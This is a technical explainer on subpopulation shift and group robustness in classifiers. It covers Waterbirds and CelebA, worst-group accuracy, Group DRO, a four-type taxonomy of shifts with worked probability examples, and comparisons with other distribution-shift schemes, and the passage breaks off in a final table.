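# Types of subpopulation shift and the benchmark suites that test group robustness

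## What subpopulation shift is and how robustness to it is scored

Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of data between when a machine-learning model is trained and when it is used. Usually, the same kinds of examples appear in both settings, but some that were rare in training are common in use. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category) can have a high average score and still fail badly on the rare kinds, and people may not notice until those kinds become common.

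The standard example is Waterbirds, in which a classifier has to label pictures of birds "waterbird" or "landbird". Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the pictures by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a sea or lake behind them and 95% of the landbirds have a forest, so the background alone is usually enough to predict the label.

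An *attribute* is a property of an example other than its label, here the background. A *group*, or subpopulation, is a subset of the data, usually all the examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Group labels* are annotations that record each example's attribute value, and therefore its group. Waterbirds comes with group labels because its makers chose every background. Most large training sets would need them added afterwards, which *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as costly or infeasible.

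*ExMap* (2024), a paper on group robustness without group labels, lists the size of each group:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Half of the landbirds in the test set have water behind them, against 5% in training. That change in shares is the shift.

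### Why ordinary training neglects small groups

Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Every example has equal weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the weight in the average. A rule based only on the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on the other 240.

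Real networks do better than this rule, but their accuracy on some groups is still far below their average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to tell blond hair from dark, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Yet the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. They had fitted the rare examples without learning to classify new ones reliably, so checking accuracy on the training data would not have revealed the problem.

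### The training and test data as mixtures

An example shows how the average hides this. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 900 from a common group and 100 from a rare one, and a model gets all of the common images and half of the rare ones right. It gets 900 + 50 = 950 right overall, or 95%. If the two groups were equally common, with 500 images each, the same model would get 500 + 250 = 750 right, or 75%. On the rare group alone, it would score 50%.

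The general form needs one set of weights for the training data and another for the test data. Write P₁, …, Pₘ for the distributions of the m groups, so that a draw from one of them is, say, a random picture of a waterbird on land. In the notation that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, the paper behind the benchmark suite SubpopBench, use for the weights:

training data = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₘPₘ

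test data = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + βₘPₘ

The α's and the β's are shares, and each set adds up to 1. For Waterbirds, in the order of the table above, α is roughly (0.73, 0.04, 0.01, 0.22) and β is roughly (0.39, 0.39, 0.11, 0.11).

If R₁, …, Rₘ are a model's average losses on the groups, its loss on the test data is β₁R₁ + … + βₘRₘ, and the shift changes its loss by the sum of (βᵢ − αᵢ)Rᵢ over the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) concludes that the effect depends on how far the weights move, how much the group losses differ, and whether weight moves towards the groups with high loss or away from them. In the example with 1,000 images, the rare group's share rose by 40 percentage points and the gap in accuracy between the groups was 50 points, which gives the observed fall of 0.4 × 50 = 20 points. If the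 rare group had vanished instead, accuracy would have risen to 100%. A model with the same loss on every group would have the same overall loss whatever the weights.

Lopsided group sizes are therefore only a warning sign. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out the best linear classifier for each of 49³ (about 118,000) mixes of four groups in the training data, then scored each classifier on balanced test data. Perfectly balanced training data gave an accuracy of 0.921. The best tenth of the mixes, many of them far from balanced, reached 0.918 or more. These results come from an idealized mathematical model whose features follow bell curves, but they also found unbalanced mixes that performed well in experiments on images and text.

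### Why the worst group stands in for every possible shift

The people who train a model seldom know β in advance. One cautious response is to prepare for every possible β, which means choosing the model whose loss under the least favourable weights is as low as possible. There are infinitely many sets of weights, so this looks hopeless, but the problem collapses to a small one. The test loss is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits there. So:

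maximum over all β of (β₁R₁ + … + βₘRₘ) = the largest of R₁, …, Rₘ

Guarding against every β is therefore equivalent to minimizing the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues argue this using linear programming, where an optimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. Here, each corner is a test set containing a single group. Training on this objective is called *group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, and its original form needs a group label for every training example.

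This may be too pessimistic, since few people will ever deploy a bird classifier only on waterbirds in forests. Sagawa and colleagues reply that the alternatives can be worse, because a method that guards against every distribution within some distance of the training data may optimize for test sets that could never occur, whereas groups let the designer use prior knowledge about which correlations are unlikely to hold. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to subpopulation shift lowers overall accuracy on data that resemble the training set, and that someone who only wants the highest overall accuracy may do better without it.

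The argument also assumes that the groups themselves stay the same and only their weights change. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states this assumption formally, but it goes back at least to *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), which lets the user decide whether the groups are classes, sub-categories, or the times and places of data collection. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) calls the assumption strong and tests it by changing the mix of bird species inside the minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the methods it compared lost a notable amount of accuracy on their worst group. Protection against every β therefore covers changes in the groups' weights but not changes within a group, such as the appearance of an unfamiliar species among the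 waterbirds on land.

### The scores

*Worst-group accuracy* is the counterpart of this objective for testing. It is the lowest accuracy the model gets on any single group. It is the main score in the field, but papers also report several others, and these can differ widely for the same model. For example, the rule that uses only the background is always right on two groups of Waterbirds and always wrong on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% while its unweighted average over the four groups is 50%.

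| Score | How to compute it | Background-only rule on the Waterbirds test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data | 95% |
| Adjusted accuracy | Plain mean of the group accuracies | 50% |
| Worst-class accuracy | Accuracy on each label; take the lowest | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on each group; take the lowest | 0% |

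Sagawa and colleagues adopted the weighting in the first row for Waterbirds because they had rebalanced the test set, so a raw average over its images would no longer describe performance on data like the training data. Adjusted accuracy is the accuracy a model would have on a test set with groups of equal size.

Worst-class accuracy needs no group labels, so it is useful when nobody has annotated the attribute. But it can miss the failure. On a test set with the same proportions as the training data, the background-only rule would get 95% of both landbirds and waterbirds right, so its worst-class accuracy would be 95%.

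One weakness of worst-group accuracy is that it depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting a group in two can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, because at least one of the two parts has an accuracy no higher than the original group's. Scores on the same dataset are therefore comparable only if they use the same groups.

Worst-group accuracy can also be based on very few images. If the Waterbirds test set had kept the training proportions, it would contain about 68 waterbirds on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With the actual 642 images, the standard error is about 2 points. Sagawa and colleagues rebalanced the test set for this reason, which they could do only because they were creating the images themselves. For CelebA, they had to use the rare groups at their existing sizes.

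Another objection, from Yang and colleagues, is that a model with high worst-group accuracy can have low precision, meaning that many of its predictions of some label are wrong. In their experiments the two scores tended to move in opposite directions, which is a serious problem for a medical classifier.

### Two meanings of one term

So far every group in the test data has also appeared in the training data, even if only 56 times. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, uses the term "subpopulation shift" in this sense. It requires the training data to include every test group but lets the proportions change, and it usually scores a model by its performance on its worst group. In one example, a model trained on satellite images from several regions of the world identifies land use with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

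*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses "subpopulation shift" for a different problem, in which the test subpopulations are entirely absent from the training data. A model might learn the category "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. In most cases the accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell by more than 30%, while human annotators lost only a little on a similar task. Koh and colleagues use the term *domain generalization* when the test groups do not overlap with the training groups, so by their definitions BREEDS is not a subpopulation shift benchmark. Santurkar and colleagues describe their version of the shift as the less studied one, and they note that their procedure could also produce the milder kind, in which only the subpopulations' frequencies vary.

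In the mixture notation, the difference is whether a group with a positive β may have an α of zero. Someone who has 56 pictures of waterbirds on land can give each one more weight in training, or at least monitor the loss on them. Without any such pictures, neither is possible, and the largest loss among the training groups doesn't include the missing group. Only what the model has learned about birds in general can help it on that group. The distinction is less sharp in practice, as Koh and colleagues concede, because a group may appear in training at a very low frequency.

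Recent papers such as those of Pan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" to mean a change in the proportions of subpopulations, but even this narrower sense covers problems that have little in common. Yang and colleagues point out that the problem depends on how subpopulations are defined. If groups combine label and attribute, the problem is the one in Waterbirds, where a model learns a misleading shortcut. If the label alone defines the groups, it is the long-standing problem of learning from rare classes, and if a demographic attribute alone defines them, it is fairness between groups of people. A method that works on one of these problems may not help with another, so readers cannot tell which problem was tested if a paper reports only that its method "improves robustness to subpopulation shift."

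Yang and colleagues therefore defined four basic types of shift. In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data, as the background does in Waterbirds. *Attribute imbalance* means that some attribute values are much rarer than others in the training data but not in the test data, for instance when few of the patients in a set of X-rays belong to a particular demographic group. *Class imbalance* is the same problem with labels, as in skin-cancer data, where benign cases far outnumber malignant ones. *Attribute generalization* means that the test data contain attribute values, or pairs of attribute and label, that the training data lack, as in the Dalmatian example. A dataset can contain several of these types at once, as Waterbirds does.

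## The four basic types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues derive their four types from a formula for the probability of a label given an input. The formula has one factor for the evidence that identifies the label, one for the attribute and one for the class. Each type of shift is a condition on the attribute or the class, and anyone can check whether it produces the harm that the type's name suggests.

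### Splitting a prediction into three factors

Let x be an input and y a label. For a given mix of training data, the ideal classifier outputs P(y ∣ x), the proportion of inputs like x that have the label y. Yang and colleagues assume that *core features* and an attribute a together describe x completely. The core features indicate the label in both training and test data, while a may be associated with the label in only one of them. In a picture of a bird, the core features might be the bill and the feet. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) had already used nearly the same split to study data in which some classes and some attributes are very rare.

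Bayes' theorem gives

P(y ∣ x) = P(x ∣ y) / P(x) × P(y)

and putting the pair (core, a) in place of x gives

P(y ∣ x) = P(core, a ∣ y) / P(core, a) × P(y)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to the top and the bottom of the fraction splits it in two:

P(y ∣ x) = [P(core ∣ y) / P(core)] × [P(a ∣ y, core) / P(a ∣ core)] × P(y)

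From left to right, these are the core term, the attribute term and the class term.

The core term times the class term is P(y ∣ core), again by Bayes' theorem, so the attribute term must equal P(y ∣ core, a) / P(y ∣ core). This is the factor by which the attribute changes the probability of the label once the core features are known. A value of 1 means that the attribute adds no information about the label beyond the core features.

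To compare two labels y and y′ for the same input, divide one formula by the other. P(core) and P(a ∣ core) cancel, which leaves the odds:

odds of y against y′ = [P(core ∣ y) / P(core ∣ y′)] × [P(a ∣ y, core) / P(a ∣ y′, core)] × [P(y) / P(y′)]

### What the formula assumes

So far this is only algebra, but Yang and colleagues make assumptions when they use the formula to compare training and test data. They assume that the core features are stable, meaning that P(core ∣ y) doesn't change, so only the attribute and class terms can cause problems. The core term as a whole can still change, because P(core) depends on how common each class is, but P(core) cancels in the odds.

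The assumption that P(core ∣ waterbird) is stable is stronger than it looks. This distribution is an average over waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, weighted by their shares. When the shares change but the groups do not, the average stays the same only if the core features have the same distribution on both backgrounds. That is plausible for Waterbirds, whose makers could paste any bird onto any background, but less obvious for X-rays, where a disease might look different in young and old patients.

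When there are several attributes, Yang and colleagues multiply together one term for each. This requires the attributes to be independent of one another, both overall and among examples with the same label. That assumption fails easily. If every hospital has its own model of scanner, for example, then "hospital" and "scanner" carry the same information, and the product counts it twice. Tang and colleagues avoid the assumption by keeping all attributes in a single term. The four types don't need it, since each concerns a single attribute.

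### The four conditions

In the definitions of Yang and colleagues, a′ is another value of the attribute, y′ is another label, and ≫ means "much greater than".

| Type | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | P(a ∣ y, core) ≫ P(a ∣ core) | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | P(a ∣ y, core) ≫ P(a′ ∣ y, core) | The two are equal |
| Class imbalance | P(y) ≫ P(y′) | The two are equal |
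| Attribute generalization | P(a ∣ y, core) = 0 for some values a | Greater than 0 for every value |

The definition of attribute imbalance also assumes balanced classes, to distinguish it from class imbalance. The definition of attribute generalization sets no condition on the classes.

To see how each condition affects a prediction, suppose there are 1,000 training images of birds and a test set in which the four groups are equally common. One blurred photo has core features that are twice as common among waterbirds as among landbirds, so in the test data, a photo like this shows a waterbird two-thirds of the time, whatever the background. Stable core features also mean that the background depends only on the label, so its probabilities can be calculated directly from the counts. The last two columns give the ideal classifier's probability that the blurred bird is a waterbird.

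| Training data | Waterbirds on water / on land | Landbirds on water / on land | Photo has water background | Photo has land background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 67% | 67% |
| Spurious correlation | 475 / 25 | 25 / 475 | 97% | 10% |
| Attribute imbalance | 475 / 25 | 475 / 25 | 67% | 67% |
| Class imbalance | 25 / 25 | 475 / 475 | 10% | 10% |
| Attribute generalization, land never seen | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 67% | undefined |
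| Attribute generalization, one pair never seen | 500 / 0 | 250 / 250 | 80% | 0% |

In the spurious correlation row with a land background, the core features favour "waterbird" by 2 to 1. But 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds have land behind them, a ratio of 1 to 19. The classes are equally common, so the odds of "waterbird" are 2 × 1/19 × 1 = 2/19, a probability of about 10%, and the classifier predicts "landbird". In the test data, that prediction is wrong two times out of three. With water behind the bird, the odds are 2 × 19 = 38, a probability of about 97%, and the classifier predicts "waterbird". That prediction is right more often than not, but the classifier's confidence is far too high.

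Under class imbalance the odds are also 2/19, but the factor of 1/19 comes from having 50 waterbirds and 950 landbirds, so it applies on both backgrounds. This bias is the easiest to undo because anyone can count the training labels, and multiplying the odds by 19 restores the correct 2 to 1. Tang and colleagues point out that the usual methods for rare classes make this kind of adjustment and don't carry over to unannotated attributes.

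### Does a rare attribute value bias the prediction?

The row for attribute imbalance gives the same predictions as balanced data. The training set meets the formal condition, since P(a ∣ y, core) is 0.95 for water and 0.05 for land. But P(a ∣ core) has the same values, so the attribute term is 1 for both backgrounds. Yang and colleagues write that attribute imbalance lowers a model's confidence on under-represented attribute values. That doesn't follow from their condition on the training data, and they themselves note that an attribute unrelated to the label contributes a term of 1.

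The lower confidence appears only if a value is rarer in one class than in the others, as in Tang and colleagues' example of a dove with brown feathers. Suppose that 10% of doves and 50% of other birds are brown, and that the two groups are the same size. Then 30% of all birds are brown, and the attribute term is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, for a brown dove and 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for a white one. If only 10% of the other birds were brown too, both terms would be 1.

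But an attribute that is more common in one class than in another is also correlated with the label, so this version of attribute imbalance overlaps with spurious correlation. Conversely, the example in the spurious correlation row, where 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 5% have land, satisfies the formal condition for attribute imbalance. *Mind the GAP* (2024), which adopts the taxonomy, describes attribute imbalance even more loosely, as any change in an attribute's distribution for a given label. Its example is MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with negation words as the attribute. Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance only, although they describe negation as highly correlated with the label "contradiction". The two types are clearly distinct only if attribute imbalance means the *same*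 skew in every class.

With that stricter meaning, the skew doesn't affect the ideal classifier. In the idealized model of Pan and colleagues, when two equally common classes both have a 95/5 skew, the best classifier ignores the attribute, so its accuracy in each of the four groups is 92.1%, the same as with balanced data.

Any harm must then come from the difference between the ideal classifier and the trained one, and an obvious cause of that difference is having few examples. Under pure attribute imbalance, the frequencies of the inputs change between training and test data but the relation between input and label does not, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that if the model can represent the true relation, ordinary maximum-likelihood training does as well as any method could, up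 to a constant factor. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, multiplied by a factor that is large when the training data carry little information about what matters on the test inputs. In the bird example, 50 of the 1,000 images have land backgrounds instead of 500, so the model would need ten times as much data to learn anything it can learn only from those images.

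More data would not help in every case. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) study models that cannot represent the true relation. A straight line fitted to a curve will follow the curve most closely where most of the training points lie. Adding points from the same mix brings the line closer to the best fit for the training inputs, which may be a poor fit for the test inputs. Weighting each example by its frequency in the test data divided by its frequency in the training data fixes this. They prove the result for kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible curves, so flexibility reduces the mismatch but doesn't by itself remove the problem. A rare attribute value can therefore do harm because the training data contained few examples of it, or because the model cannot fit every value well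 and fits the common ones best.

Underrepresenting a subgroup in the training data often does not reduce accuracy on it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on eleven versions of each dataset, raising a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the total size fixed. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On images of skin lesions, accuracy on one of the source collections was almost 10% lower if the model had never trained on images from it. How much a subgroup's share affected accuracy was not related to how rare the subgroup had been in the earlier training data, or to how badly the model had done on it.

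Their explanation is that a subgroup's share matters when the model represents its members differently from other examples with the same label. They measure this difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε within each label, changing the shares changes a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This theorem covers classifiers trained on top of a fixed representation. In their experiments, the correlation also held, with larger effects, when they trained whole networks from scratch.

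One test used red or green handwritten digits, and the task was to tell even from odd. Changing the share of red digits barely affected accuracy on red digits, but changing the share of digits above five greatly affected accuracy on those digits. The second result fits the formula poorly because the digit an image shows is the core feature, not a separate attribute. A model trained without 7s has no basis for classifying a 7 as odd, and removing the 7s changes P(core ∣ odd), which the formula assumes is constant. Some of the harm that people blame on attribute imbalance may arise because the evidence for the label itself differs between groups.

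### When the core features settle the label

The definition of spurious correlation has a different problem. Read literally, it excludes the field's standard example of a spurious correlation. The definition requires that P(a ∣ y, core) ≫ P(a ∣ core). But Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that in many of the usual datasets the core features determine the label completely, as the bird's body does in Waterbirds and hair colour does in CelebA. P(y ∣ core) is then 1 for the correct label, and an attribute such as the background cannot raise it further. The attribute term is therefore 1, and the condition cannot hold.

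Even when the core features are imperfect, the attribute term cannot exceed 1/P(y ∣ core), because no probability exceeds 1. For the blurred photo with balanced classes, this limit is 1.5, and the 97% in the table corresponds to a term of about 1.46. The definition requires a term much greater than 1, which is possible only if the label is improbable given the core features.

There are a few ways to make the definition work. It applies as written if the core features are noisy, as they are in the model of Pan and colleagues. One could also take "core features" to mean the features a particular network extracts from the image, which are usually fewer than the image contains. Or one could drop the core features from the condition and ask only whether P(a ∣ y) is much greater than P(a). That version describes Waterbirds and is close to what the usual measure of spurious correlation captures.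 But if the ideal classifier does not need the background, this version cannot explain why a trained network relies on it.

Puli and colleagues look for the explanation in the training procedure. They built a dataset with 300 numbers per example. One number is the label itself, +1 or −1. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the standard classification loss, then tested it on data in which the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. A model that used only the number equal to the label would have scored 100% on both groups.

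The reason is that when a linear model can fit all its training data in many ways, this kind of training drifts towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. An example's *margin* is the model's score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the model is also confident. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature, so the model can use smaller weights by relying on the shortcut. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the 100 or so exceptions, but the model can fit those through their noise, which is different in every example and so doesn't help on new data. Puli and colleagues prove that the resulting model depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise dimensions for the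 number of exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

Noisy and perfect core features can therefore lead to the same low accuracy on waterbirds on land, but they call for different remedies. If the core features are noisy, the background helps the model classify the training data, and collecting more data with the same mix only teaches the model to use the background more precisely. If the core features are perfect, the ideal classifier for the training data is also the right one for the test data, and a better training procedure might find it. Puli and colleagues changed the loss to favour equal margins on all examples. On several image and text tasks, this did as well as or better than two-stage training methods that need more computation, and it needed no attribute annotations for the training set.

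### Attributes missing from the training data

The last two rows of the bird table both count as attribute generalization, but they behave quite differently. If no training image has a land background, then P(a ∣ y, core) and P(a ∣ core) are both 0 and the attribute term is 0/0. The training data are then compatible with any answer, rather than favouring a wrong one. Reweighting cannot help, because the weight for a land image would be its frequency in the test data divided by zero. This is why Gogolashvili and colleagues have to assume that the training inputs cover the test inputs.

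If landbirds appear on land and only waterbirds on land are missing, the term is well defined and equals 0. The ideal classifier for these training data assigns zero probability to "waterbird" for every bird on land, even when the core features strongly suggest a waterbird, as long as they leave any doubt. This is the extreme case of a spurious correlation, and reweighting cannot help with it either.

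How a model behaves in either case depends on its assumptions about the data. Alloula and colleagues' digit classifier could handle a colour that was absent from its fine-tuning data because it had learned to represent the digits in nearly the same way whatever their colour. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) explicitly assumes that the label and the background each make a separate, additive contribution to a score for how well an image fits a group. The score for waterbirds on land, if that group is missing, is then the score for waterbirds on water plus the score for landbirds on land, minus the score for landbirds on water. Under that assumption, the paper proves that its method extrapolates to missing combinations, within limits set by which groups are in the training data. The same calculation is impossible for a background that never appears, because its contribution can't be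 estimated from the data. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) found that existing methods for group robustness performed poorly on unseen combinations of attributes.

### Mixed types and the limits of the scheme

Yang and colleagues intend the four types as building blocks, and half of the twelve datasets in SubpopBench contain more than one. The formula can separate their contributions. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, so the class term gives odds of about 0.30 for "waterbird". A land background multiplies these odds by about 1/19. The combined odds are 56 to 3,498, or about 1 to 62, before the bird's appearance is considered. A method that corrected only the class imbalance would still leave odds of about 1 to 19 for "waterbird" on a land background.

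Pan and colleagues describe the same space of mixtures with three numbers: the share of one class and, for each class, the fraction of examples whose attribute matches the label. Spurious correlation means that both fractions are high, and class imbalance means that the class share is far from one half. In pure attribute imbalance, one fraction is high and the other is correspondingly low, such as 0.95 and 0.05. Real datasets can fall anywhere between these cases, which is one reason the older categories of distribution shift often don't fit. Pure attribute imbalance is a covariate shift, and pure class imbalance is a *label shift*, in which only the class frequencies change. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) presents subpopulation shift as a problem that neither category covers.

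Yang and colleagues list two further limits of their analysis. They consider one attribute at a time, although earlier work they cite found that making a model rely less on one spurious attribute can make it rely more on another. They also leave out errors in the labels and attribute annotations. These errors matter most for small groups. If annotators recorded the wrong background for 2% of the waterbirds in the spurious correlation row, about 10 of the 475 waterbirds on water would be put in the group of 25, and more than a quarter of the images in that group would not belong there.

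## Other ways of dividing distribution shift

Papers on distribution shift also use terms such as "low-data drift", "diversity shift" and "covariate shift", often for the same datasets. Some of these terms closely match one of the four types, but others have no counterpart because they come from schemes designed to answer different questions.

### The label as one attribute among several

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each example by K attributes, y¹ to yᴷ, and treat the label as simply the attribute that the classifier has to predict. In a picture of a coloured shape, the label might be the shape and another attribute the colour. They assume that hidden factors generate both the attributes and the input x. Averaging over those factors gives

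p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) × p(x ∣ y¹, …, yᴷ)

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what inputs with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume that only the first factor changes between training and test data. If every combination counts as a group, this is the familiar mixture in which the group weights change but the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same.

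The model has no core features, so it avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues' definition has when the core features determine the label. In this model, a spurious correlation means that one attribute helps predict another in the training data, given the remaining attributes, while all attributes are independent in the test data. Waterbirds fits this description whether or not the bird's body determines the label.

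*Low-data drift* means that some attribute value is much rarer in the training data than in the test data. *Unseen data shift* is the extreme case, in which the value never occurs in training. Wiles and colleagues also require the training data to contain at least two other values, so that a model has a chance to learn to ignore the attribute. A training set of bird pictures with only water backgrounds would not meet this requirement.

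They argue that these shifts are enough to build any shift in a label and one other attribute, because spurious correlation controls p(label ∣ attribute) and the other two control p(attribute). But class imbalance doesn't fit clearly into this scheme. If the share of waterbirds on each background falls from 50% to 5%, p(waterbird ∣ background) changes, but the background and the label remain uncorrelated. One could call this low-data drift in the label, since the label is an attribute too, but their experiments only make values of the *other* attribute rare.

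The scheme's advantage is that an experimenter can adjust the severity of each shift. For a spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues combine all the correlated examples with N uncorrelated ones. For low-data drift, they keep N examples of the chosen attribute values, and setting N to 0 gives unseen data shift. For spurious correlations, N is always at least 1, because otherwise the data would not show which of the two attributes is the label. They also vary the size of the training set and the share of wrong labels.

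"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compares 19 methods on six image datasets, using more than 85,000 trained models. Four of the datasets show simple shapes or toys under controlled conditions. The other two are Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, and iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras. On average across the datasets, CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value, worked best for spurious correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, worked best for low-data drift.

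The results behind these averages differed widely between datasets. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on the four simpler datasets, but the best methods on Camelyon17 were data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and DANN, which removes information about the attribute from a network's features. Two other network architectures did best on iWildCam. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simpler datasets but harmful on Camelyon17.

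Results could differ even with the same images and the same type of shift. On dSprites, a dataset of coloured shapes, every method named the colour of unseen shapes almost perfectly, but performance varied between methods when they had to name shapes in an unseen colour. Label noise had little effect on the methods' relative performance. With less training data, standard augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still did well. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

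Their numbers are not directly comparable with the worst-group accuracies in other papers. They measured ordinary accuracy, mostly on test data with evenly distributed attributes, and their baseline network already oversampled the rare parts of the training data.

### Whether the test data contain new features

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, ask whether the features in the test data also occur in training. Let z stand for features that do not cause the label, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in the test data. Some values of z occur in only one of the two datasets. Call that set S, and call the set of shared values T. Then

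diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ over y of |p(y ∣ z) − q(y ∣ z)| dz

Diversity shift measures how much of the data in two datasets has features found in only one of them. Correlation shift measures how much the association between shared features and the label differs between the datasets. A square root in its formula reduces the influence of features that are rare in either dataset. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

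The earlier example of 1,000 bird pictures with a balanced test set illustrates these measures. The only feature in z is the background, which has two values, so the integrals become sums. Under spurious correlation, each background makes up half of each dataset, but the probability of "waterbird" on water is 0.95 in the training data and 0.5 in the test data. The probability of "landbird" on water also differs by 0.45, as do both probabilities on land. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45.

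The table below repeats the calculation for the other training sets. Its last three columns contain simpler measures from *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024), a paper on choosing a training method from a dataset's properties. They are the share of training images in which the label and background match, the share in which the bird is a waterbird, and the share in which the background is water. A value of 0.5 means no shift.

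| Training data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Label and background match | Waterbirds | Water backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Class imbalance | 0 | 0 (0.45 without reweighting) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Land never seen | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
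| Waterbirds on land never seen | 0 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Attribute imbalance scores zero on both of Ye and colleagues' axes, as balanced data does. A rare background adds no diversity shift because it still occurs in both datasets, and no correlation shift because it is equally common with both labels. Low-data drift, one of the three shifts described by Wiles and colleagues, has no equivalent in Ye and colleagues' two, although Ye and colleagues call the three "very similar" to their own.

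Class imbalance disappears because Ye and colleagues assume that each label makes up the same share of the training data as of the test data, and they resample the data to make this true. Without that step, class imbalance would produce the same score as the spurious correlation.

Jiang and Teney's measures separate these cases, since spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance each change a different number. For the real Waterbirds training set, the values are 0.95 for spurious correlation, 0.23 for class imbalance and 0.26 for attribute imbalance. The last follows almost entirely from the other two, because if 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each kind have the matching background, about 26% of the pictures must have water in them. The measures show empty groups less clearly. When waterbirds on land are missing, all three values look moderate, although the four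 group sizes can be calculated from them.

### Estimating the two integrals

Real photographs don't come with a list of the features in z, so Ye and colleagues estimate them with a network. They train it on equal numbers of labelled images from the training and test data to predict which of the two each image came from. The network reduces each image to eight numbers, which stand in for z. They then estimate the densities p and q by placing a small bump at every data point and adding up the bumps. Regions where either density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are clearly above zero count towards correlation shift.

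Ye and colleagues tested their estimates on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which colour is associated with the label. They kept the strength of that association at 0.1 in the training data and raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the test data. As expected, the estimated correlation shift rose steadily from 0.00 to 0.67, while the estimated diversity shift stayed at zero. Two general measures of distance between distributions hardly changed.

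| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 | 0.00 |
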